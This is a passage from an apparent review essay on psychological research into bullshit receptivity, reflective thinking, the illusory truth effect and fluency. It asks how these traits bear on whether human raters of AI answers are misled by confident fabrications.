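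The correlation with quotation ratings was −0.12 in Study 3 and −0.14 in Study 4, so better reasoners seem to have rated the quotations slightly lower as well in both studies. Pennycook and colleagues treat these as different results because only the second was significant, and they take the first as a sign that reflective people are not just more sceptical of everything that sounds profound. But the second was significant mainly because the sample was larger.

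With samples this small, the two discrimination results, 0.23 and 0.10, could easily come from the same underlying value. Pooling them gives about 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.25. On this evidence, reflective people judge statements more strictly and may also be slightly better at telling nonsense from meaningful statements.

Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018) found stronger support in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, which asked 1,015 adults in Sweden how "meaningful and worth considering" they found seven empty sentences and seven genuine ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. Scores on the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test correlated at −0.35 with ratings of the empty sentences, +0.16 with ratings of the genuine ones, and +0.42 with the discrimination score. Strictness can't explain this pattern, because more reflective people tended to rate the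 genuine sentences higher.

The genuine sentences were also easier to tell from the empty ones among the Swedish items. They averaged about 4.3 and 2.6, compared with 3.05 and 2.72 for the American items in Study 3. Asking whether a sentence is meaningful is also fairer to someone like Dan than asking whether it is profound.

People who click through a long survey without reading will rate both kinds of sentence alike and also get the puzzles wrong, so differences in effort would produce a correlation even without any difference in ability. Erlandsson and colleagues recorded how long each person took, which correlated at 0.40 with the discrimination score and at 0.33 with the reflection test. Holding time constant reduces the correlation between the two from 0.42 to about 0.33, so effort explains some of the relation but not most of it. Effort may also help explain the finding in the paper's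 title, that discrimination predicts prosocial behaviour, because the behaviour it predicted best (0.36) was agreeing to answer more survey questions for charity.

Erlandsson and colleagues preferred to analyse the two ratings separately because difference scores have awkward statistical properties. For example, subtracting one rating from the other removes what they share but keeps the random error in both. In Study 4 of the original paper, the receptivity score had a reliability of 0.89, but the reliability of the discrimination score works out to only about 0.75. Measuring discrimination as reliably as receptivity therefore requires more items.

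### How much is general generosity?

Ratings of nonsense and of meaningful sentences are nearly always positively correlated. The correlation between receptivity and ratings of motivational quotations was 0.38 in Study 3, 0.43 in Study 4, and 0.21 in Sweden.

Pfattheicher and Schindler (2016), in *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views*, report a still higher correlation of 0.52 between receptivity and ratings of what they call mundane statements, among 196 American crowdworkers. The label "mundane" appears to be a mistake. Their sample item, "A wet person does not fear the rain", is one of the motivational quotations, and their participants gave the items an average of 3.16, while the truly mundane statements in Study 3 averaged 1.44. Erlandsson and colleagues also read the 0.52 as a correlation with genuinely profound sentences. The label matters because if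 people who see depth in random words also saw it in remarks about newborn babies, the scale would be measuring little more than a tendency to give high ratings.

The figure from Study 3 for truly mundane statements is 0.26, or 0.19 without the 22 people who rated them unusually highly. So a general readiness to rate things highly contributes to receptivity scores but isn't the main influence on them. It contributes more when the comparison sentences also sound deep.

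### Nonsense about physics

Someone who isn't impressed by vague, profound-sounding statements might still fall for technical jargon, which is closer to what raters see in a model's answers. Psychologists tested this in 2020 in three studies with a total of 1,948 Americans. They made ten statements by replacing the central words of physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary. One statement included the phrase "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Participants rated how truthful each statement was, from 1 to 5.

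Scores on this scale correlated at 0.60 with scores on the original one, although the researchers had expected no correlation or even a negative one. Assuming normal distributions again, about 70% of people who score above the median for one kind of nonsense also do so for the other. A separate scale of vague statements about health, relationships, economics and politics correlates about as strongly with the original. These are the best signs so far that receptivity is a general trait. It is not a single trait, though, because a statistical model with two related traits fitted the ratings much better than a model with one.

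In the first two studies, about 900 participants also rated ten real laws of physics. They rated the real laws 3.01 on average and the fake ones 2.75, so they could barely tell them apart. Their ratings of fake physics correlated at 0.62 with their ratings of real physics, slightly more than with their ratings of mystical nonsense. On unfamiliar technical material, the receptivity score mostly measures how much a person trusts statements that sound scientific, true or not.

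The researchers concede that the genuine laws may have been too hard for the participants. One was a convoluted version of the second law of thermodynamics. This is a flaw in a test of whether people can tell real laws from empty statements, but raters face much the same difficulty when they compare two confident answers on a subject they never studied.

A habit of agreeing with things doesn't explain much of this. In one of the studies, the researchers measured that habit with a personality questionnaire that includes pairs of opposite statements, where agreeing with both is a sign of the habit. It correlated at only 0.16 with receptivity to fake physics and 0.18 with receptivity to mystical nonsense. The measure is rough, with ten questions, so it probably misses some of the tendency.

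In the third study, scores on a seven-question science quiz also had no clear relation to how true participants found the fake laws. The questions were basic, such as whether the centre of the Earth is very hot, and knowing the answers doesn't help someone judge a claim about a stiff photon. Faith in intuition predicted receptivity to fake physics, but less strongly than it predicted receptivity to mystical nonsense (0.25 against 0.38).

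### Nonsense about business

In *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale*, Littrell (2026) applied the method to corporate language in four studies with 1,018 participants. A program inserted random buzzwords into the sentence patterns of real executives' quotations, and working adults in Canada and the United States rated how much "business savvy" each statement showed. One generated sentence includes the phrase "a renewed level of cradle-to-grave credentialing".

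Littrell mixed these with real quotations from business leaders. The ratings fell into two groups, one for empty statements and one for genuine corporate speech, so liking the first is not the same as liking business language in general. People who were more receptive to the empty statements tended to be weaker at analytic thinking and to score higher on other scales of this kind. Insurance Business, in *‘Corporate Bull----’*, quotes the paper's conclusion that "more cognitively sophisticated workers" are less impressed by empty statements in particular, rather than by corporate speech overall, even when the analysis allows for their ratings of the real quotations. This agrees with the Swedish results and is further evidence that less receptive people detect emptiness rather than rate everything more strictly.

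The separation may be less clean outside the study. According to *Corporate bullshit considered harmful*, Chuniversiteit's summary of the paper, participants in the first study could hardly distinguish some of the real quotations from the generated statements, so Littrell left six statements out of the analysis. Leaving them out improved the scale, but ordinary business prose still includes statements that are this hard to tell apart.

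Receptive employees also did worse on tests of workplace decision-making. Insurance Business reports that receptivity to empty statements was the only significant predictor of performance in a regression that also included job satisfaction, trust in supervisors and opinions of their leadership. None of those three controls measures reasoning ability, and receptive people also do worse on tests of fluid intelligence, so lower fluid intelligence may explain some of the effect.

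A consultant's blog, PostQuantum's *Science Confirms What Large Corporate Survivors Already Knew*, adds that the corporate scale predicted these decisions better than the original scale did. If so, a scale predicts better when its nonsense resembles the nonsense people meet on the job, and raters of model answers would be best tested with a scale built from model answers. Littrell found, as earlier researchers had, that people who are receptive to one kind of empty statement tend to be receptive to others. But the scales correlate only moderately, so a person may reject Chopra-style statements and still be impressed by corporate ones.

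### People who produce it

In three studies with 826 participants, reported in *You can't bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)*, Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021) found that people who more often bullshitted to impress or convince others, called persuasive bullshitting, were more susceptible to several kinds of misleading information. One might expect the opposite, since people who often bullshit know the tricks, and there is separate evidence that frequent deceivers are better at spotting deception.

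Lower ability doesn't fully explain the result, because the relation held when the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and analytic thinking style. In the corporate studies too, participants who reported more persuasive bullshitting were more impressed by the generated business statements. These studies rely on people's own reports of how often they do it, so anyone who does it unknowingly won't score high. They also don't establish why people who report more persuasive bullshitting are more receptive to empty statements. Such people may admire the style wherever they meet it, or may not often ask whether a statement is true, including their own.

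### Openness

The personality trait of openness might be expected to raise receptivity, since open people enjoy abstract ideas. Pennycook and colleagues collected a short personality questionnaire that covers openness in Study 4 but didn't analyse it. They do distinguish reflexively open people, who accept information without much processing, from reflectively open people, who look for information in order to examine a question critically. Reflexive openness should make people more receptive, and reflective openness less. Consistent with the second prediction, people in Littrell's corporate studies who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were less receptive to the empty statements.

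Sterling, Jost and Pennycook (2016), in *Are neoliberals more susceptible to bullshit?*, raised the related possibility that American liberals' greater open-mindedness might make them especially susceptible to new-age statements. But among the 1,948 Americans who rated the fake physics, social conservatism had a correlation of 0.29 with receptivity to mystical nonsense. In Sweden, the correlation between receptivity and self-placement on a left-right scale was −0.01. Political position is a poor stand-in for openness, so we can learn little about openness itself from these figures.

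### Objections to the scales

Some critics deny that the statements are empty. Pfattheicher and Schindler recount an exchange in which a commentator named Dalton argued that "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" might express something true from a transcendent Buddhist perspective. Pennycook and colleagues replied that "bullshit that is viewed as profound is still bullshit", because the sender, not the reader, determines whether a statement is bullshit. Here the sender was a program choosing words at random.

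The reply is right about the word, but it doesn't fully justify the measurement. The instructions asked people to take a moment to think about what each statement might mean. A participant who did so and found a worthwhile interpretation of their own gets the same high score as one who was impressed without understanding anything. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume a statement in a psychology study is meant to convey something. Part of the receptivity score therefore reflects a willingness to assume that the writer meant something, which is reasonable with most sentences.

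A high score on the scale may not mean that a reader will believe confident fabrications. Charitable interpretation can give meaning to a vague statement, but it can't make the invented Zurich trial real. Someone who is good at finding meaning in poetry could score high and still want to see a reference for the trial.

Culture is a more practical problem. In Western samples, paranormal and pseudoscientific beliefs are less common among analytic thinkers. In *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs*, Majima, Walker and colleagues (2022) compared 666 Japanese with 650 Western participants and concluded that this relation was absent in Japan, but the data from their first study look more like a weaker relation. The reflection test correlated with paranormal belief at −0.49 among Western participants and −0.26 among Japanese participants, and with pseudoscientific belief at −0.45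 and −0.27. All four correlations were significant.

Those correlations concern beliefs, not ratings of empty statements, so they suggest only that a low reflection score may not mean the same thing everywhere. The scale still works when translated into Swedish. But Study 1 of the original paper included only students whose first language was English, and vocabulary was the strongest predictor of their scores. For a rater who works in a second language, a high score could reflect unfamiliar words as much as uncritical thinking.

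Familiarity affects both kinds of test. Pfattheicher and Schindler note that some crowdworkers take part in studies regularly and may already know the materials. Anyone who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before can answer "five cents" from memory and be scored as reflective. Prior exposure is unlikely to have created the main finding, since the correlation was −0.33 among Canadian students and −0.35 in a general Swedish panel, but it makes an individual crowdworker's score harder to interpret. Familiarity may also affect how people rate the statements. In Study 2, the 45% of participants who knew of Chopra rated the generated statements lower than the others did (2.3 against 2.6), perhaps because they recognised the style.

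Scores are also harder to interpret for individuals than for groups. With the spread and reliability found in Study 4, a person who scores 2.6 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.1, a range that covers a large share of the sample. The scale is sometimes less reliable than that. In *The Relationship between Bullshit Receptivity and Willingness to Share Misinformation*, a study of climate misinformation, the ten-item version had an alpha of only 0.65, which would widen the range to roughly 1.7 to 3.5 if the spread of scores were the same. Even a high alpha shows only that people answer the different items consistently in one sitting. Only retesting can show whether the same person would get a similar score a month later.

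## Why easy reading feels like truth, and who resists it

Hiring reflective raters may not solve a data team's problem, even if empty statements impress them less, because they may still believe convincing fabrications. One likely reason fabrications convince people is processing fluency, which is how easily a person reads and understands a text. People tend to take ease as a sign of truth, and reflective people seem to do so about as much as everyone else.

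The usual explanation has three steps. First, the reader faintly notices that a sentence was easy to read. The reader then mistakes the source of that ease, which can come from clear print, simple wording or having seen the claim before, but feels much like the ease of reading something one knows to be right. Finally, the reader treats the ease as evidence that the claim is true. For example, "A 2014 trial in Zurich found 38% fewer colds" is easy to read because it resembles many other health stories, and a rater may take that ease as a sign that it fits the facts.

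### A sensible shortcut

This habit has a reasonable basis. A fact has one true version and many false ones, so people usually meet the true version more often than any particular false one. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2025), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, use a formal model to show that believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate if the source is credible but sometimes makes errors. Suppose a friend answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and makes errors at random. If the friend gives the same answer on two occasions, the chance that it is right rises to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%.

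Good writing can be informative in a similar way. Suppose 80% of people who know a subject can write a smooth, specific answer about it, but only 30% of those who don't know it can. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the writer knows the subject should raise that to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%, after reading a smooth answer. Now suppose a language model writes smoothly 95% of the time whether or not it has the facts. The same calculation gives 50%, so a smooth answer is no evidence that the model has the facts. Repetition also loses its value as evidence if the model makes the same mistake every time somebody asks.

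The figures are invented, and the link doesn't disappear completely with real models. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, for example, answers that expressed certainty were right more often than hedged ones. But raters learned the shortcut from reading human writers, few of whom could make up a convincing clinical trial in seconds, as a model can.

### Legible print and repeated claims

In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether ease of reading itself affects belief by varying the colour of statements but not their content. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out clearly from the background and some in colours that didn't. People judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones true at about the chance rate. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic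 and Musch, 2025) cites the experiment as support for the role of fluency in judgments of truth. Other researchers have found similar effects with rhyme, which makes a saying easier to process but no more accurate.

Most of the evidence, however, comes from studies of repetition. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and people gradually came to rate these as truer than the new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment today, participants read some statements, do something else for a while, and then rate the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones.

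Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated that repeating a claim raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a normal distribution, the average person rates repeated claims about as highly as a person at the 64th percentile rates new ones. The effect is small but could change a close decision. Repetition raised belief in false statements about as much as in true ones, and a paraphrase raised belief as much as the original wording did.

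The illusory-truth effect varies a lot between studies, and what people do on first reading accounts for much of the variation. The effect was 0.47 when they simply read the statements and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. When they judged the truth of each statement from the start, it fell to 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that it disappears when people concentrate on accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested which of these tasks a preference rating most resembles. A rater deciding which answer is better may be checking claims or doing something closer to rating them for interest.

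It is also unclear how far results on repetition apply to polished writing. Raters usually read an answer once, though they may see the same invented trial again in a second answer from the same model. Ye and colleagues describe an alternative to the fluency explanation, called the referential theory, in which a first reading links the parts of a claim in memory and people later judge the claim truer because those links are coherent. Both explanations could be true, but if the links account for most of the effect of repetition, good writing won't make a new claim seem much truer.

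The evidence for subtler cues is weaker. Henderson (2021), a doctoral thesis on what makes trivia statements feel true, studied concrete wording as well as repetition. An earlier experiment found that people believe concretely worded statements more than abstract ones, which would be a worry with fabrications full of names and numbers. When Henderson and colleagues repeated that experiment twice with larger samples, the effect was close to zero. We can therefore be fairly sure that repetition makes claims feel truer, but less sure that good style does so by the same mechanism.

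Side-by-side comparison may make the problem worse. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites earlier work in which the truth effect appeared reliably only when people saw fluent and less fluent statements together. Readers seem to notice that a statement is easy to read mainly when they can contrast it with a harder one. The meta-analysis had too little data to settle this, since only five of its 366 effect sizes came from experiments in which some people saw only old statements and others only new ones. If this holds, a polished answer would gain more from its fluency next to a clumsy one than it would alone, and fluency would give neither of two equally polished answers an advantage.

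### Do reflective people resist it?

Analytic thinkers ought to be harder to fool, because they are more likely to question a first impression. But a good memory and a quick mind could also make someone easier to fool, because a person who takes in more on first reading might find the claim more familiar the second time.

De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, tested both ideas in seven studies with 2,196 people. Six used trivia, such as "Othello was the last opera of Verdi", and one used political headlines. Repetition raised belief in all seven. In one of the trivia studies, people judged 72% of the repeated statements true and 56% of the new ones. The researchers then correlated how much more each person believed repeated statements than new ones with measures of ability and thinking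 style.

| Measure | People | Evidence for no relation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 606 | 21 to 1 |
| Need for firm answers | 207 | 11 to 1 |
| Reliance on intuition (questionnaire) | 1,074 | 11 to 1 |
| Analytic thinking (questionnaire) | 1,074 | 21 to 1 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 1,258 | 8 to 1 |

The last column gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the measure is unrelated to the effect than if it is related. The comparison assumes that any relation would probably be sizeable, so a very weak one could also produce these numbers. The individual studies show no consistent pattern either. People who described themselves as more rational were more susceptible in one study and less so in another.

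On the receptivity scale, by contrast, people who do well on the same reflection test tend to give lower ratings. People can't work out which opera was Verdi's last by reflecting, so a reflective person who doesn't know still has only a feeling to go on.

There is a statistical objection to these null results. A correlation can't show up if the experiment measures each person's susceptibility badly. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, reanalysed 32 studies to see how well such experiments measure individuals. They use this formula:

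reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Here L is the number of old statements each person judges, along with the same number of new ones. The signal-to-noise ratio γ is the spread of people's true susceptibilities divided by the random variation in a single judgment. Its median across the studies was 0.41. Four of the seven studies in the table used ten old and ten new statements, which at the median γ gives a reliability of only 0.46. Reaching 0.80 with the same γ would take 48 of each.

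If the true correlation between reflection and susceptibility were −0.30, it would appear as about −0.18, given a reliability of 0.46 for the susceptibility measure and some error in the reflection test. A study with 336 participants, the size of one of the three that used the test, would detect that about nine times in ten. This estimate is rough because the formula suits rating scales better than the true-or-false answers in that study. The largest study used headlines, which usually give a low γ, so its null result is weaker evidence than a sample of 723 would normally provide. Poor measurement could be hiding a weak relation with reflection, but probably not a strong one.

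Other traits have given mixed results. In five experiments, Newman, Jalbert and colleagues (2020, *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition*) found some evidence that people who enjoy effortful thinking are more swayed by repetition, but only when nobody had warned them about false statements. Stump and colleagues (2022) found that repetition had a stronger effect on people who dislike uncertainty, but mainly after ten minutes rather than after a week.

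### People do differ, though not by reflection

People may not all be equally susceptible. In *The truth revisited*, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) reanalysed eight datasets with 1,105 people and concluded that in five of them, some participants believed repeated claims less than new ones. Using their model, they estimated that share at roughly a fifth, but they could identify only about 1% of the participants in those five datasets as such with reasonable confidence.

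More recent evidence is against such reversals. De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2026), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 200 judgments from each of 113 people in Belgium and 430 in the UK, in five sessions over 33 days. Repetition had a stable effect close to zero on many participants and a large effect on relatively few, and the researchers found no evidence that it made anyone believe claims less. Zajdler and Schnuerch now take the same view, although Schnuerch led the earlier study.

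With less data, these differences are easy to miss. Calio and colleagues tested 166 people twice, about a week apart, using 20 old and 20 new statements each time. A person's result in the first session barely predicted their result in the second, which the researchers attribute mainly to unreliable measurement.

There may well be raters whom repetition hardly affects, but a reflection test is a poor way to find them, and choosing reflective raters won't remove the effect. Asking raters how susceptible they are is no better at identifying them. In one experiment in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, participants predicted how much repetition would sway them and other people. They underestimated the effect, especially for themselves, and their predictions had no significant relation to how much it actually swayed them.

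### Claims from speakers who don't care

Knowing that a source is unreliable should help people resist its claims, but the kind of unreliability may matter. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in which John Petrocelli and two colleagues tested whether people guard less against a bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense of someone indifferent to truth, than against a liar.

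In the first experiment, 204 students rated 42 statements, half of them false. The researchers attributed the statements to an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter. Students believed the average person most and the liar least. This ranking is reasonable because a bullshitter, who ignores the truth, will sometimes say something true by accident.

The second experiment added repetition. In it, 293 students rated statements for interest and later judged the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. The researchers told one group that the author had been instructed to include obvious lies, and another that the author had written with no regard for the truth. Half the students heard this before they read anything, and repetition affected them less, whichever group they were in. The other half heard it only after the first reading. Among them, students told about the lies corrected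 for them, but those told about the author's indifference to the truth went on believing the repeated false claims. A third experiment with 318 students found the same pattern, even though the researchers told everyone that exactly half the statements were false. This makes it unlikely that students simply assumed liars were wrong more often.

Raters are arguably in the same position as the students who were told that a speaker was indifferent to the truth, since most people know that chatbots make things up but few think of them as liars. This comparison is an inference, because Petrocelli's speakers were human. He also points out to Dolan that the students only read a description of such a person and never saw one at work. It is also uncertain whether an early warning helps, since general warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference at either stage across the studies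 in the meta-analysis.

### Does difficult text make people think?

Text that is hard to read might make people more careful, an effect Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007. They gave the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, printing it in a clear font for half of them and in small, pale italics for the rest. Of the students who read the clear font, 90% got at least one question wrong, compared with 35% of those who read the italics. The researchers concluded that struggling to read the questions had prompted students to check their first answers.

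The result became well known, but it has not held up. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and many colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, involving more than 7,000 people in all. The font made no difference to the number of puzzles people solved, even when the researchers looked separately at people of higher or lower ability, or at different settings. People did take slightly longer over the faint text.

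This failure doesn't undermine the finding that legible statements seem truer. Alter claimed that difficulty improves reasoning, whereas Reber and Schwarz claimed only that it lowers belief. A reader can trust a faintly printed statement less without thinking harder about it.

### Mistaking obscurity for depth

Readers may even think better of a text because it is difficult. In a 2010 essay on what he called the guru effect, the anthropologist Dan Sperber observed that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". In his account, readers ordinarily assume that people say things worth understanding. When a writer they respect is obscure, they attribute the difficulty to the depth of the thought and work harder to find a meaning. Whatever meaning they find seems to justify the effort, and their respect for the writer grows. Admirers who see one another making the same effort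 become more confident that there is something to find.

This seems to contradict the fluency account, in which people believe what they find easy. But readers partly learn how to interpret ease. In experiments by Christian Unkelbach, participants first went through statements in which the hard-to-read ones were usually true. Afterwards, they judged repeated statements false more often than new ones. Respect for an author could work similarly, by giving readers a flattering explanation for the difficulty.

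A sentence can also be easy to read but hard to understand. If it has simple grammar and familiar words but makes no sense, the reader gets through it smoothly and then can't say what it meant. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that analytic people are more likely to blame the sentence for this, while others blame themselves. The same thing could happen when a technical passage contains a fabrication. A rater who can't follow a paragraph about receptor binding may conclude that their knowledge of the subject is more limited than the model's. That is usually true, but the paragraph can still be wrong.

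### What experts notice

A person who knows the subject doesn't need to judge a passage by how it feels. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this with short explanations of psychological findings. Some were good, and others only restated the finding in different words. The researchers gave half of each kind an extra phrase about brain scans and brain regions that had no bearing on the explanation's logic.

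They gave these to 81 people with no training in neuroscience, 22 students on an introductory neuroscience course, and 48 people who had or were working towards advanced degrees in the field. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The untrained people also gave higher ratings to explanations that mentioned the brain, and the effect was largest for bad explanations. The students responded similarly, even at the end of the course. The irrelevant phrase did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

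In 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reported four experiments in which irrelevant neuroscience had the same appeal to 385 college students. Students who did better on measures of analytical thinking were no more resistant to it. This fits the results on repetition and suggests that knowledge of the field, rather than a general habit of critical thinking, protected Weisberg's experts.

Formal education in another field doesn't seem to help much either. Kimmo Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees who were used to reading research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. Eriksson had taken a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper and added it to one of the abstracts, where it made no sense. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher,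 but Eriksson found no such effect among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Some of the groups were small once the 200 people were split by field, so the evidence that a nonsensical equation impresses some graduates is stronger than the evidence about which graduates it doesn't impress.

Knowledge helps only if people use it. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite studies in which repetition made people believe claims that contradicted what they already knew, and one in which it swayed professional content moderators. In another study, older adults resisted repeated statements they knew were false, while younger adults with the same knowledge did not. When a claim was new to them, both groups were equally susceptible. A fabricated study will always be new to the rater, and a specialist who has never heard of the Zurich trial has to decide whether nobody ran it or they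 missed it.

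## Whether these traits predict who is misled by AI answers

Few raters are specialists in the questions they judge, so data teams want another way to predict who will believe a fabrication. The evidence so far is mixed. Reflective people give empty sentences lower ratings than other people do, but repetition sways them about as much. Neither result shows how they would judge a wrong answer from a language model.

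Researchers have studied this question indirectly, through tasks in which people take an assistant's advice, judge short statements, or guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text. People who reason well tend to do better at all three, though the links are modest. No published study appears to have compared raters' scores on tests of reflection or receptivity with their preference labels.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

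Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Each person worked through seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Most could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The experiments used these reflection puzzles as the task rather than as a measure of the person. As traits, Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI, need for cognition, and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems).

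In the first experiment, people without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). They were also about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than people working alone, although half the advice was wrong.

Participants opened the chat on only about half the puzzles. When they opened it and the assistant was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. This figure overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answer was always the one that comes to mind first. People working alone already got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who answered "ten cents" would have given that answer anyway. The 14-point loss measures the harm better. Since wrong advice could only affect people who asked for it, the loss comes to about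 27 points on the puzzles where they asked.

Whether people solved a puzzle depended much more on the assistant being right if they had high trust in AI, and somewhat less if they were high in need for cognition or fluid intelligence. Across all three experiments, the odds of solving a puzzle were 16 times higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. For someone one standard deviation above average in trust in AI, that ratio was 2.8 times larger, or about 45. It was about 13 for someone equally far above average in need for cognition, and about 11 for fluid intelligence.

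Some of that protection would probably not carry over to raters. A person who can work out that the ball costs five cents can reject "ten cents" without being suspicious of the assistant, but nobody can work out by reasoning whether the Zurich trial took place. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition also opened the chat less often, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably less likely to adopt its answer. When Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments and looked at people who had asked and received a wrong answer, they did find more resistance among those high in need for cognition. However, this analysis compared following the advice with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle, so it again favoured good puzzle-solvers.

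In the second experiment, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted how often people followed the assistant. The analysis seems to have counted right and wrong advice together, so this may not be a failure to replicate. A discerning person follows good advice and rejects bad advice, so they needn't follow the assistant less often overall.

The result for trust has a different weakness. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the assistant may have led them to report more trust in it.

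Taking advice also differs from comparing two answers. Someone who distrusts AI can ignore the assistant and rely on their own answer, which helps when the assistant is wrong. A rater has to choose between two answers, usually both from a model. General distrust lowers the rater's opinion of both and gives no reason to choose the accurate one. Trust in AI, the strongest predictor in these experiments, may therefore matter much less in preference data.

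### Whether money and feedback help

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

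But the rewarded group also did better without advice. On a single puzzle with no assistant, 64.2% of them succeeded, compared with 42.4% of the control group. When the assistant was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. Success rates therefore fell by about 19 percentage points in the rewarded group and about 12 in the control group. One unaided puzzle per person is a rough baseline, but these figures don't show that the rewards made wrong advice less harmful. The rewards may simply have made people work harder.

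Extra effort should help less when nobody can work out the answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI nearly always got these questions wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people with access to AI advice, this incentive raised the share of correct answers from 7–11% to 14–17%. In the first two of these experiments, people with neither AI advice nor the incentive got 28% right.

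In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as answers do for a rater. With no money at stake, people declined to respond to 35% of the questions when they saw no AI answer and 1% when they saw one. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants were protected because they didn't open the chat, which isn't an option when the answer appears automatically.

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback alone. Their participants answered 30 reasoning questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. With feedback after each conversation, people sided with a consistently correct model 67% of the time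 and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, they sided with the correct model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Raters seldom learn whether the answer they chose was true, so their situation is closer to that of the participants who got no feedback.

Jones and colleagues also found that people who scored high on need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion. Their resistance is useful only if they resist bad arguments more than good ones. The conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. A finished answer gives a rater more than a bare statement but usually less than a conversation, so the size of the effect may be different for raters.

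### Telling true statements from false ones

The clearest evidence on how well people tell true claims from false ones comes from research on misinformation. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) measured 15 traits in two studies. In the first, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines true or false. In the second, 222 people, most of them British, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Half the items in each study were true.

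From these judgments the researchers calculated two scores for each person:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true statements that the person called true, and F is the share of false statements that the person called true. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ measures discrimination and is zero for someone who guesses. c measures response bias and is higher for people who call more statements false. In the vaccine study, the average person called 66% of the true statements and 24% of the false ones true. This gives a d′ of 0.41 + 0.71, or 1.12, and a c of 0.15, so this person discriminates fairly well and leans slightly toward calling statements false.

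The correlations with some of the traits were:

| Trait | Discrimination, headlines | Discrimination, vaccines | Strictness, headlines | Strictness, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Bullshit receptivity | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.14 | −0.48 | −0.23 | 0.06 |
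| Openness | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Hubeny and colleagues found that receptive people were worse at telling true from false. They had expected receptive people to accept too much of everything, as an earlier study using the same method had found, but the link with strictness was weak in their first study and absent in their second. This matters for preference data because a rater's strictness largely cancels out when they compare two answers, but poor discrimination doesn't. The result also makes it less likely that a receptivity score reflects only generous rating, though the evidence comes from just two samples.

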